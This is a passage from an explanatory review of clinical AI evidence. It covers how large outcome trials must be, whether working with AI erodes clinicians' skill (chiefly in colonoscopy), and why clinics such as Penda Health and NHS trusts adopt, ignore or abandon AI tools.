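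Alerts can also bypass the patient's own clinician. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarizes a study of software that automatically called the hospital's rapid response team when a patient seemed to be deteriorating. The team went out more often and fewer inpatients died. The study did not randomize patients, so other changes in the hospital may explain part of the fall in deaths. If the effect is real, it suggests that alerts work better when they send somebody to the bedside than when a busy nurse or doctor has to act on them.

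Faster work does not always help patients either. *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* found that hospitals moved stroke patients through key steps more quickly after they began using the AI tool, but clinical outcomes did not measurably improve. The study had no control group, so it could have missed a small benefit or harm.

### How many patients an outcome trial needs

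Many things besides an AI's advice influence whether a patient dies (*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, 2026). Deaths are also rare, so trials must be very large to detect an effect on them.

Let *p* be the share of patients who have the event without AI and *q* the share who have it with AI. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, the total number of patients in two equal groups is roughly:

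- Patients = 2 × 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

The Kenyan researchers randomized officers rather than patients, so they multiplied their figure by 1.5. They also allowed for losing 10% of patients. The table applies both allowances to the formula.

| Event | Without AI | With AI | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure, cut by half | 2.0% | 1.0% | 7,700 |
| Treatment failure, cut by a quarter | 2.0% | 1.5% | 36,000 |
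| Treatment failure, cut by a tenth | 2.0% | 1.8% | 244,000 |
| Death or hospitalization, cut by a quarter | 0.4% | 0.3% | 183,000 |

The first row is the effect the trial was designed to detect, and the second is close to its best estimate. Because the difference between *p* and *q* is squared, detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many patients. Bilal Mateen, the PATH executive and an author of the trial, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

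The trial enrolled nearly 800 patients a week. At that pace, enrolling 36,000 would take most of a year and 183,000 about four and a half years. The Kenyan trial tested GPT-4o as it stood in May 2025, and by the time the results appeared in June 2026, OpenAI had released much stronger models. In a trial lasting several years, the researchers would have to keep an outdated model running or replace it partway through. Replacing it would be more useful to hospitals, which want to know whether a service with a regularly updated model helps patients, but nobody could then tell which version had produced the result.

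AI models that read images change too, though perhaps more slowly. MASAI enrolled its last patients in 2022, using version 1.7 of its software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on past Norwegian mammograms. Version 2.1 gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. Both versions gave that score to about 45% of interval cancers, which screening had missed. MASAI's findings on interval cancers may therefore still apply to the newer software, at least with respect to the model's own accuracy.

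Larger trials are possible where a national programme already collects the data. EDITH, a British breast-screening trial, plans to include 660,000 women and follow them for four years after their screening episode, according to the University of Warwick. The ISRCTN entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, lists three groups. AI replaces the second reader in one group and sorts the examinations in another. In the third, two people read each examination, as they do now. Primary care has few registries that collect such data, which is partly why the Kenyan team had to telephone nearly ten thousand people.

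### A trial of AI alone against an assisted clinician

None of these trials randomized patients between AI alone and an AI-assisted clinician, so none can settle the dispute between Emanuel and colleagues and the AMA. EDITH won't settle it either, because a person will still read every image. Google plans a randomized study with Included Health, a US provider of online care. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) describes it as a comparison of conversational AI with standard practice. Unless the clinicians providing standard care also use AI, this study won't compare AI alone with AI-assisted clinicians either.

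Google's earlier study at a Boston hospital tested the feasibility of having its AMIE system interview patients by text before urgent care appointments, while a person watched the conversation for safety problems. ReachMD reports that AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases. Its diagnoses were about as good as the primary care clinicians' and its plans were about as safe, but the clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective. Each patient still saw a clinician, so the study can't show what would have happened if patients had relied on AMIE alone.

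Breast screening comes closest to a fair test. The Spanish trial *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) compared reading with and without AI on the same 31,301 women. In the AI strategy, software alone cleared the low-risk examinations, and radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%. The strategy found more cancers, but it also called back 14.8% more women for further tests, and this increase did not meet the trial's standard for what was acceptable.

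Judging by the workload figure, the software cleared roughly 20,000 examinations by itself. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, standard reading found 11 cancers among them, or about one in 1,800, and most were subtle. The AI strategy missed another 13 cancers in examinations that radiologists did read, and standard reading missed 54 that the AI strategy found. Because every woman had both readings, doctors could treat the 11 cancers, and the trial cannot show what would have happened to those women otherwise. It also doesn't show whether a single radiologist with AI would have caught those cancers.

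A better design would randomize only the women whose mammograms the software rates as low risk. The software's result would be final for half of them, and a radiologist would read the other half's images with the software's rating on screen. Other women would get the same care in either group, so including them would only dilute the comparison. By the formula, detecting a rise in interval cancers from 1.5 to 2.0 per 1,000 would take about 220,000 low-risk women, which is a very large trial but a third the size of EDITH.

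Insulin dosing would give an answer sooner, because patients can reach their best dose within weeks. According to Medical Economics, the insulin trial that Emanuel and colleagues cite compared a voice-based AI with standard care by physicians, not with physicians who had the AI's advice. A new trial could send the AI's recommended dose directly to half of the patients and have a clinician approve or change it for the other half. If 50% of one group and 60% of the other reached their best dose within eight weeks, a trial of about 850 patients could detect the difference. But dangerously low blood sugar is much rarer than slow dose adjustment, so a trial of that size could miss a serious difference in how often each arrangement causes it.

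## Does working with AI wear away clinical skill?

A clinician who reviews an AI's answers must be able to tell when one is wrong. That ability usually comes from doing the task unaided many times, and reviewing alone may not maintain it. If the skill fades, a hospital could still have a human in the loop, but one who catches fewer errors each year. The *JAMA* article predicts something like this and gives it as one reason to think that AI alone will pull ahead of AI-assisted physicians. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey of US health-care workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians feared losing skills by relying too much on AI.

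### Lost skills, skills never learned, and mistaken learning

*AI as Teammate* (2026) defines deskilling as the decline of a skill someone once had, through long disuse while AI does the work. It is fairly easy to notice because earlier assessments show how good the person used to be. The remedy, restoring the practice that AI displaced, is also simple in principle.

A trainee who has always had AI may never acquire the skill. Simar Bajaj, a medical student, and the surgeon Joseph Sakran argued in the *Guardian* that doctors who forget how to reason may relearn it, but those who never learned may not be able to, IT之家 reports. Trainees asked for possible diagnoses used to struggle, give an incomplete list and learn from the embarrassment of what they had missed. Trainees can now get a nearly complete list from OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians, without that struggle. Because those who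 have always had AI have no earlier score for comparison, the gap in their skill may stay hidden while they are using it.

A trainee can also learn the AI's errors. If an AI rarely marks flat growths in the bowel, a trainee who learns from its markings what a growth looks like might conclude that flat growths are normal tissue, and miss them with or without the AI. More practice wouldn't correct this unless a person or a laboratory result showed the trainee what the AI had missed.

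### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma or cancer. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

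Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021. The software marked suspected growths on the screen, and the examination date determined whether it was on. The researchers compared unaided examinations from roughly the three months before AI arrived with those from the three months after, excluding the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the change. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years of experience.

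| Period | AI | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | none | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived | off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived | on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The rate fell in all four clinics.

News reports usually leave out the last row. Even with the AI on, endoscopists found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before they started using it, though this difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, either the AI's help did not make up for the skill the endoscopists had lost, or something else reduced detection in all the later examinations.

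Several other factors could explain the fall in detection. Venet Osmani, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the endoscopists may have been tired or rushed. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find, and the researchers did not know why more than a third of all patients were examined. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. Zhou also found it unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random.

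Only a large difference between the two groups of patients could explain the whole fall in adenoma detection. Endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. For age alone to lower the detection rate by 6 points, the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 points, but the median age fell only from 62 to 59. An unrecorded difference would need to have about as large an effect as that 29-point drop, though several smaller causes could together explain the fall.

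*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) relays another objection, that two other measures did not fall significantly. The objection is weak for the average number of adenomas per examination, which dropped from 0.54 to 0.43. That is about a fifth, the same proportion as the main result, and the study was too small to rule out chance. The objection is stronger for advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer. Endoscopists found 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after, although the interval is wide enough to include a fall of nearly half.

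The researchers told The Hospitalist they were surprised that rates fell more in clinics that started with higher ones. They offer a simple explanation in their article. A clinic that scores unusually well in one three-month period has often been lucky and will tend to score lower in the next.

Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the endoscopists had changed their habits. If the effect is real, a change in habits seems more likely than a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that endoscopists became less focused, and cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less across colonoscopy images when AI was marking the images. A lapse in attention harms a patient as much as a lost skill does, but it should be quicker to reverse.

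### Two studies that found no loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the endoscopist found any polyp, or growth, of at least 5 mm. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

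| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 past colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group clearly gained or lost skill between the first phase and the last. Among the experienced endoscopists, three got worse and three got better. The odds ratio for that group was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12, so a fall from 28% to 23% remains possible. The AI also didn't help them while it was on, which suggests that they never relied on it much and so their own skill was at little risk. Because of the 5 mm limit, the study would also miss a loss of skill confined to the smallest polyps.

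Pedersen and colleagues think timing could explain why their result differs from the Polish one. The Polish endoscopists were switching between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so for them a temporary effect could have worn off.

Timing can't explain the Japanese result, though. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a hospital with AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, where endoscopists worked both with and without it for three years. Detection without AI did not decline. Endoscopists who had started with a rate of 25% or more improved even in the rooms without AI, which may mean they had learned from it, while those who started lower stayed about the same. Over three years, ordinary improvement could have masked some loss. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that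 welcomes the result, notes that the team included developers of the software. (The editorial also says that the Polish fall was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, but that study had none.)

Budzyń and colleagues suggested that randomized trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because endoscopists in the comparison examinations had grown used to AI and did worse without it. A much larger American study, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), compared veterans' hospitals that received AI with others that did not. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% in the 42 hospitals with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% in the 97 without it. AI still showed a benefit even though endoscopists at the comparison hospitals had not grown used to the study's AI. The study did not measure how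 the endoscopists with AI performed when it was off.

This evidence makes a large and lasting loss of skill among experienced endoscopists unlikely over months, but a temporary lapse remains quite possible. None of the evidence covers a decade of use. Lenharo describes accountants who had relied on automated software for more than ten years and, once it was no longer available, had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

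### Trainees

Rachael Bedard, a physician who teaches, writes in The Straits Times' *AI made me a better doctor. It may be making doctors-in-training worse* (2026) that AI helps an experienced doctor but may harm students and residents. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled five randomized trials with 3,158 patients and found that trainees and less-experienced endoscopists detected more adenomas with AI than without it. But it calls the effect on trainees' later unaided work the priority question for research.

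A trainee's score with AI therefore doesn't show what the trainee has learned. An editorial described in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warned that the tools could become a crutch, hiding a lack of skill until somebody takes them away.

Two small studies had more hopeful results. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later work of endoscopists who had trained with and without AI, and concluded that training with it improved their colonoscopies. Only six endoscopists were compared, so one or two gifted trainees could account for the result. In the other study, the less experienced Norwegians did no worse after losing the AI, but their last phase came about 17 months after their first, and they should have improved in that time anyway. Three of the seven also did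 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

The clearest experiment on learning comes from software. Lenharo reports that researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 engineers a basic coding task and randomly assigned half of them to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers who had used AI scored 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code. That is worrying for any plan that relies on juniors to check an AI's work, though a single coding task is very different from a medical residency.

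### From deskilling to autonomous AI

The argument that deskilling favours AI alone needs four premises:

1. Clinicians who work with AI lose the skill of doing the task unaided, or never acquire it.
2. They also become worse at checking the AI.
3. Practice without AI cannot prevent this at a reasonable cost.
4. A weakened reviewer makes decisions worse than the AI would make alone.

One disputed study found a loss of unaided skill among experienced clinicians who worked with AI, while two others found none. The concern is more plausible for trainees but has been tested less.

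Checking an AI's work is a different task from working without AI. An endoscopist using AI has to bring the whole bowel wall into view, dismiss false markings and notice growths that the AI failed to mark. Only the last closely resembles unaided detection. The Polish study measured what endoscopists found with the AI off, so it can't show how many of the AI's misses they would have caught with it on. The engineers' difficulty finding errors is more direct evidence that AI use can also harm the ability to check, but those engineers were learning something new.

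The Polish study raises doubts about whether regular practice without AI preserves skill. After AI was introduced, the endoscopists still did 47% of their examinations without it, and the fall appeared in those examinations. If the loss was real, switching the AI off on some days did not prevent it. However, the endoscopists got no special feedback on those days, and nobody had told them to treat them as practice. Mori told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

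The last premise is the weakest. Suppose 100 patients have an adenoma, the AI marks it in 90, and the endoscopist spots 5 of the other 10, so together they find 95. If the endoscopist's skill fades and they spot only 2, the pair still finds 92. The pair does worse than the AI alone only if the endoscopist also dismisses more than 2 correct markings. A deskilled clinician who defers to the AI adds cost but little benefit, while one who is still confident in their own judgment could do harm. None of these colonoscopy studies measured how often that happens.

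### Protected practice and fallback plans

Other people see the same evidence and want more human practice rather than less human involvement. Catherine Menon, another expert quoted by Science Media Centre, shares Emanuel's concern about cyberattacks and adds that an attack could leave patients worse off than before AI arrived. Replacing clinicians would make this problem worse, because nobody would stay in practice.

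In a letter published under the Polish study's title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that clinicians who have a reliable tool will practise some things less and focus more on others. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities needed when the tool is absent or wrong. They recommend scheduled work or simulation with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Separate audits matter because a combined figure could rise while unaided skill fell. Bajaj and Sakran want trainees to handle cases regularly without AI, much as US aviation authorities advise pilots to fly by hand occasionally.

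If AI adds about 4 percentage points to detection, as in the veterans' hospitals, then switching it off for one examination in ten to let clinicians practise unaided would mean missing an adenoma in about 4 more patients per 1,000. Practising on recorded examinations with known findings would avoid these misses and give clinicians the feedback that the Polish endoscopists lacked. For scans and photographs, clinicians can commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, so the patient still gets the benefit of both.

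Hospitals needn't preserve every skill. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade says he once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, they could handle many of those complications without opening it. How much skill a hospital should keep depends on what happens when the AI tool fails. A clinic can postpone routine colonoscopies for a day, but a stroke unit needs someone on duty who can read a brain scan without it.

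### An experiment that would settle it

A trial with separate groups would be more reliable than the randomized crossover trials that Budzyń and colleagues call for, because any lasting change in skill would carry over from one period of a crossover trial to the next. The trial could randomly assign endoscopists to work for a year with no AI, with AI in every examination, or with AI plus regular unaided practice and feedback on what they missed.

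Everyone would take two tests at the start, every three months, and again some months after the AI was removed. In the first, they would review recorded examinations without AI. In the second, they would review recordings with the AI's markings, some of them wrong, and be scored on how many errors they caught and how many correct markings they dismissed. Because everyone would see recordings of equal difficulty, a change in the clinic's patients could not distort the scores.

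People may concentrate harder in a test than at work, so the trial should also count adenomas in real examinations during short periods with the AI off. Detecting a difference between 28% in one group and 24% in the other would take about 3,800 such examinations in total, by the formula in the previous section. Allowing for differences between endoscopists might double or triple that number.

| Result after a year | What it would support |
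|---|---|
| Unaided skill holds up with AI | Deskilling is no reason to change who decides |
| Unaided skill falls, but checking does not | Clinicians can go on reviewing the AI, with cover for outages |
| Both fall, except in the group with practice | Protected practice |
| Both fall in both AI groups, and clinicians dismiss more correct markings | AI alone for that task, if it is accurate enough and the hospital has another fallback |

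Trainees would need a separate trial, starting before they have learned to work with or without AI and lasting until they practise independently. Some of the recordings should show growths that the AI usually misses. If trainees who learned with AI missed those growths in particular, even with the AI off, they would have learned its errors and not just learned too little.

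## What makes clinics adopt, ignore or abandon AI tools?

In February 2024, clinical officers at Penda Health could use AI Consult for any patient by pressing a button in the patient's record, but they seldom did. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* tracked 258,106 visits to Penda's 16 clinics over eight months. Staff used the tool in 56,050 of those visits (21.7%), and use rose from 4% of visits at the start to 47% at the end.

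The software hardly changed in that time, but the number of patients it could help grew more than tenfold, because advice can only improve a visit if the clinician reads it. If the advice prevented an error in one of every ten visits in which an officer asked for it, it would have prevented 4 errors per 1,000 visits at the start and 47 at the end. The number of errors prevented probably grew less than this, since an officer who rarely asks is likely to ask about the hardest cases.

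Use also varied between clinics. Agweyu and colleagues' review of the tool's safety found that by September 2024 officers used it in 80.6% of consultations at the Kangemi clinic and 40.7% at Umoja 2. Korom and colleagues reported that staff used this version in about 60% of visits, compared with 47% in the adoption study. Much of that gap is probably because the adoption study counted every visit, including laboratory and well-baby visits in which staff hardly used the tool.

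### How an officer came to ask, or not

The adoption study also drew on interviews, observation and group discussions with 42 staff, 26 of them clinical officers. From these the researchers mapped five decisions in a visit:

1. After the first questions and measurements, the officer decides whether to use the tool at all. If the case looks familiar, the answer is often no.
2. The officer chooses which kind of advice to request.
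3. The officer reads the advice and decides whether to follow it.
4. If the patient has had a test or scan, the officer decides whether to ask the tool about the result.
5. The officer adopts the tool's treatment plan or writes a different one.

Good advice can go unused at any of these steps. By September officers were asking the tool for advice in 47% of visits, and in the safety review they changed their notes in 38% of the consultations where they had asked. If both figures held everywhere, the tool would have led officers to change their notes in about 18% of visits.

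Penda had added a one-paragraph summary because officers found the original answers too long for a busy clinic. The summary accounted for 61% of all requests and the long "comprehensive consult" for 15%. Requests for the long version alone fell only slightly, from 1,914 in June to 1,731 in September, although the study describes it as almost completely abandoned. Requests for the summary alone rose from 3,572 to 11,637 over the same period and made up most of the growth. One clinician used the summary to save time and the long version for complex cases and for learning.

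The study attributes some of the underuse to overconfidence, because clinicians can't tell when they are confidently wrong. Suppose they feel unsure about 30 of 100 patients and sure about the other 70, and make 9 errors in the first group and 14 in the second. Their error rate is lower when they feel sure (20% versus 30%), but a tool that they consult only when unsure can prevent at most 9 of the 23 errors.

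The researchers did not check the visits in which nobody pressed the button, so they can't say how many errors officers missed this way. Korom and colleagues have better evidence from the next version, which also ran invisibly for officers who had no access to it. About 40% of those officers' visits ended with at least one concern that the software rated as critical. Many of these concerns were probably real, because physicians who reviewed a sample of visits by officers with and without access found treatment errors in 68% of those that ended with a red rating for treatment, compared with 34% of those that ended with a green one. The 34% error rate also means that a green rating is weak evidence that the treatment is right.

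### Advice without a request

The adoption study recommends that developers look for alternatives to tools that wait for the clinician to ask. Penda had already built one, which it introduced in January 2025. Whenever the officer types in and then leaves an important field, such as the history, diagnosis or medication, the new version checks the record. It then shows a green tick, a yellow bell that the officer may open or ignore, or a red alert, which opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

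Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first ran the model when the officer sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. An early design showed nothing when the model had no concerns, so officers waited in case an alert was coming, until Penda added the green tick. Replies slowed down when many officers used the tool at once, so Penda reworked the code until replies took less than three seconds on average. Penda also decided that a fast model would be more useful than a slower one that reasoned better.

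The tool fit poorly partly because some officers wrote their notes after the patient had already gone to collect the drugs, so an alert about the prescription came too late. Penda coached officers to write during the visit, which Korom and colleagues describe as a major change for some of them.

### Too many alerts

Clinicians who see too many unhelpful alerts start to ignore all of them, which is called alert fatigue. Penda tried to prevent this in its instructions to the model. A missing vital sign, such as temperature or pulse, triggers a red alert because the officer can't choose tests sensibly without it. Gaps in the patient's history also triggered red alerts at first. The missing questions were reasonable, but asking them all would have changed the officers' work too much, so Penda relaxed the rule. Testers also found a fault that produced a chain of pop-ups, because acknowledging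 one red alert set off another check while the officer was still typing.

Even after these changes, officers saw many red alerts. Among officers with access, the share of visits in which at least one first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% during the study. An officer who saw 20 patients a day would have had a red rating for seven to nine of them. Some officers complained of alert fatigue, of advice that kept changing, and of red alerts that called a treatment incomplete when they had given a single immediate dose. Among officers who could not see the alerts, the share of visits with a red rating stayed at 45% to 50%, so those who could see them had learned to avoid some. They may have been giving better care, or they may have learned to write notes that the software would not rate red.

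Alerts can also slow a clinic down. In the study by Korom and colleagues, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, and the difference was greatest in visits where the software ran many checks. The later randomized trial found no such slowdown.

### Coaches and league tables

Making the advice automatic did not ensure that officers acted on it. In the first weeks, officers who could see the alerts left 35% to 40% of visits with an unresolved red rating, about the same as officers who could not see them. Some alerts did not appear reliably. During this period an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died after the software issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another breathing check. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician had seen the alerts.

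Penda then appointed champions at each clinic, respected colleagues who explained the tool and coached others every week. Leaders used real cases in teaching sessions to show how an alert had improved a patient's care. They also told each officer how often their visits ended in red and how they ranked against their peers, which surprised many. The share of visits that ended in red fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

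Before this campaign, officers with the tool made 4.3% fewer treatment errors than those without it (95% confidence interval from 3.0% more to 11.1% fewer). During the campaign, they made 12.7% fewer (6.8% to 18.3%). The coaching may explain only part of this change, because the intervals overlap and Penda was also improving the tool's speed and alert thresholds during the first period.

Ranking people by unresolved alerts is risky because an officer can clear alerts by accepting bad advice or finding wording that turns the light green, as well as by fixing real errors. By the end, at least a tenth of the officers with the tool left no visits in red, but in the later trial by Agweyu and colleagues, reviewers judged a few of the red alerts unsafe. A hospital that copies the ranking should also count the alerts that its clinicians were right to overrule.

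The trial added no incentives or enforcement, so its patient results don't show what the same software could achieve with weekly coaching.

Doctors may underestimate how much their colleagues influence them. In the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 88% of US physicians said validation of a tool's safety and effectiveness by a trusted body mattered in adopting it. Only 48% said the same of a recommendation from leaders in their practice or specialty, and 44% of knowing other physicians who used it. Penda's officers might have given similar answers before their champions started work. Training is also limited in the United States, where about 73% of physicians had received some training in AI, but only 11% of those had received "a lot" from any source.

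### Local drugs and local shorthand

A tool loses credibility when it recommends a drug that the pharmacy can't get. Staff in the adoption study said that AI Consult sometimes did this, or suggested tests that clinics like theirs don't normally do. Its advice on fluids for dehydration and on diabetes drugs sometimes differed from Kenya's national protocols, and it once mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic.

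The safety review found more errors of this kind. The model expanded "FGC", which meant "fair general condition", to "female genital circumcision". It also flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. Invented or inaccurate content appeared in 3.4% of the answers, so an officer who asked ten times a day would meet such an error about every three days, and a mistake about a familiar cough syrup is easy to spot and remember.

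In 2019 and 2020, before it used any AI, Penda added local rules to its records in the form of decision trees for some common conditions. Within a year its adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%, though other improvement work ran at the same time. The rules did not help with conditions they did not cover. For the new AI Consult, Penda put summaries of Kenyan guidelines and details of its own clinics into the model's instructions.

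Internet access is another local condition. Officers said the first version became hard to use when the network failed or the records system froze. Penda is better equipped than most Kenyan clinics, so these failures would probably be a bigger obstacle elsewhere.

### Buying and installing a tool in England

Penda worked with its records supplier to redesign the tool and could tell its own staff how to use it. Most hospitals have to buy a finished product, connect it to older systems and get several departments to agree.

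Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, followed a £21 million programme to introduce AI for chest X-rays and CT scans at 66 of England's 124 acute hospital trusts. The trusts belonged to 12 regional imaging networks, 10 of which took part in the research. The researchers interviewed 51 people, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents.

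NHS England expected the networks to sign contracts by November 2023 and begin using the tools in December. The three networks that the researchers studied most closely signed in March, May and September 2024. By June 2025, 18 months after the planned start, 43 of the 66 trusts were using the tools. The programme may have gone slightly worse than the interviews suggest, because one of the two networks that did not take part in the research was having serious trouble with it.

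Choosing a product took much longer than planned. Each network assembled a panel of clinical, technical and other specialists, who scored between four and nine bids. Some panel members doubted that they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart, and suppliers sent more technical documents than the panels could absorb. Losing suppliers questioned decisions, and some brought legal challenges. The ten networks ultimately chose products from only two of the sixteen bidding companies. Much of the work was probably duplication that a joint purchase could have avoided.

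Then each trust had to connect the tool to its own systems for storing and reporting images, which often came from different suppliers. One network had already standardised these systems, so it could do more of the work once for all its trusts. Another standardised them during the programme, which may help with its next AI tool but delayed this one. Trusts also had separate safety and data-protection procedures, and many could not or would not accept another trust's forms. Some approval committees met infrequently. At one trust, the safety officer joined a long project meeting and went through the documents there, which sped up the decision.

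Interviewees thought dedicated project managers made an important difference. These managers arranged meetings, chased approvals and knew whom to ask. In trusts without one, clinical staff did this on top of their ordinary work, or network staff tried to do it for several trusts at once.

Eight networks planned to train "super users", who would then teach their colleagues. Staff had to learn that they must finish their own reading before opening the AI's result. One trust decided to keep a log of trained staff but recognised that this would be harder in an emergency department, where more people use the system and staff change more often. The training did not address some senior clinicians' wider concerns, including who would be responsible for a missed disease.

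### Does a framework predict any of this?

Ramsay and colleagues organised their research using the NASSS framework (non-adoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability). Trisha Greenhalgh and colleagues published it in 2017 to explain why health technologies that work in a pilot often fail to become routine. It covers seven domains: the illness, the technology, its value, the people who must adopt it, the organisation, the wider system, and how all of these adapt to one another over time. Users rate each domain as simple, complicated or complex, and the more domains are complex, the less likely the technology is to last.

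The NHS programme provides evidence on five of the domains.

| Domain | What happened in the NHS programme |
|---|---|
| Technology | Trusts had different image systems, so staff often had to repeat the connection work |
| Value | Leaders hoped for shorter waits, but seven networks struggled to supply the data that would show them |
| Adopters | Busy staff had little time for training, and some senior clinicians had doubts |
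| Organisation | Trusts had separate approval procedures, and only some had a project manager |
| Wider system | National money and pressure to cut waiting lists started the programme, and the winter workload slowed it |

Most of these domains look at least complicated, so someone using the framework would have correctly predicted a slow start, but so would anyone who had installed software in several hospitals. The framework gave no indication of how long the delay would be or which trusts would be late. This study cannot test the framework either, because the researchers used its categories to write their questions and interpret the answers, so they were bound to find material for each category.

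Researchers could have tested NASSS properly by rating all 66 trusts in 2023 and checking two years later whether the 23 still not using the tools had been rated the most complex. Until someone runs a test like this, NASSS is best used as a checklist. It might have prompted a planner in 2023 to ask how many image systems the trusts had, and the answer would have shown that a December start was unrealistic. A follow-up evaluation, *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*, will examine what the tools cost and how staff and patients experience them.

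### Autonomy, trust and a product that failed

Clinicians resist some AI tools even after every committee has approved them. Khumalo and Alaqra (2026), in *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, interviewed 18 professionals in cancer care and one medical AI developer. In one case, radiologists resisted a tool because nobody had told them about it early enough, and they continued to resent it although other institutions had accepted the same product. The way it was introduced is a likely explanation, though the institutions may have differed in other ways.

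Interviewees also described colleagues who resisted algorithms that worked, because they wanted to reach the answer using their own knowledge. Consulting clinicians may reduce this resistance. In the AMA's survey, 55% of physicians wanted a say in decisions about adopting AI, and another 30% wanted to be responsible for those decisions. Most of Khumalo and Alaqra's interviewees had played little part in designing the tools they used, and several said the tools did not fully meet their needs.

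Clinicians usually trusted AI tools more as they gained experience with them, and sometimes they trusted them too much. Some who began as sceptics later felt uneasy about an examination that the AI had not also checked. A manager who looked only at usage figures would mistake this overreliance for successful adoption.

The interviews include one clear failure. A hospital tested a commercial product before buying it, but once clinicians began using it, it produced too many false positives. Khumalo and Alaqra do not name the product or say what caused the problem. One possible cause is that test collections often contain far more disease than a clinic sees. Suppose a tool flags 90% of cancers and 10% of healthy patients:

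| | Test set | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with cancer | 500 | 10 |
| Correct flags | 450 | 9 |
| False flags | 50 | 99 |

The tool is equally accurate in both columns, but one in ten of its flags is false in the test, compared with eleven in twelve in the clinic. A hospital can measure its own rate of false flags before buying by running the tool silently on its ordinary patients for a few weeks. Penda ran its tool silently for the officers who had no access, and some NHS trusts did the same before switching their tools on.

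Other projects failed for different reasons. One hospital built its own system, which performed worse than commercial rivals. Another tool was so poorly connected to the hospital's other systems that the person running it called it "a pain". Another interviewee had tried models for reading tissue samples that worked for one group of patients but gave erratic results for another. Even satisfied users may have to give up a tool if its maker closes, and one interviewee wondered which of the many new companies would still exist in five or ten years.

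### Note-taking has spread further than help with diagnosis

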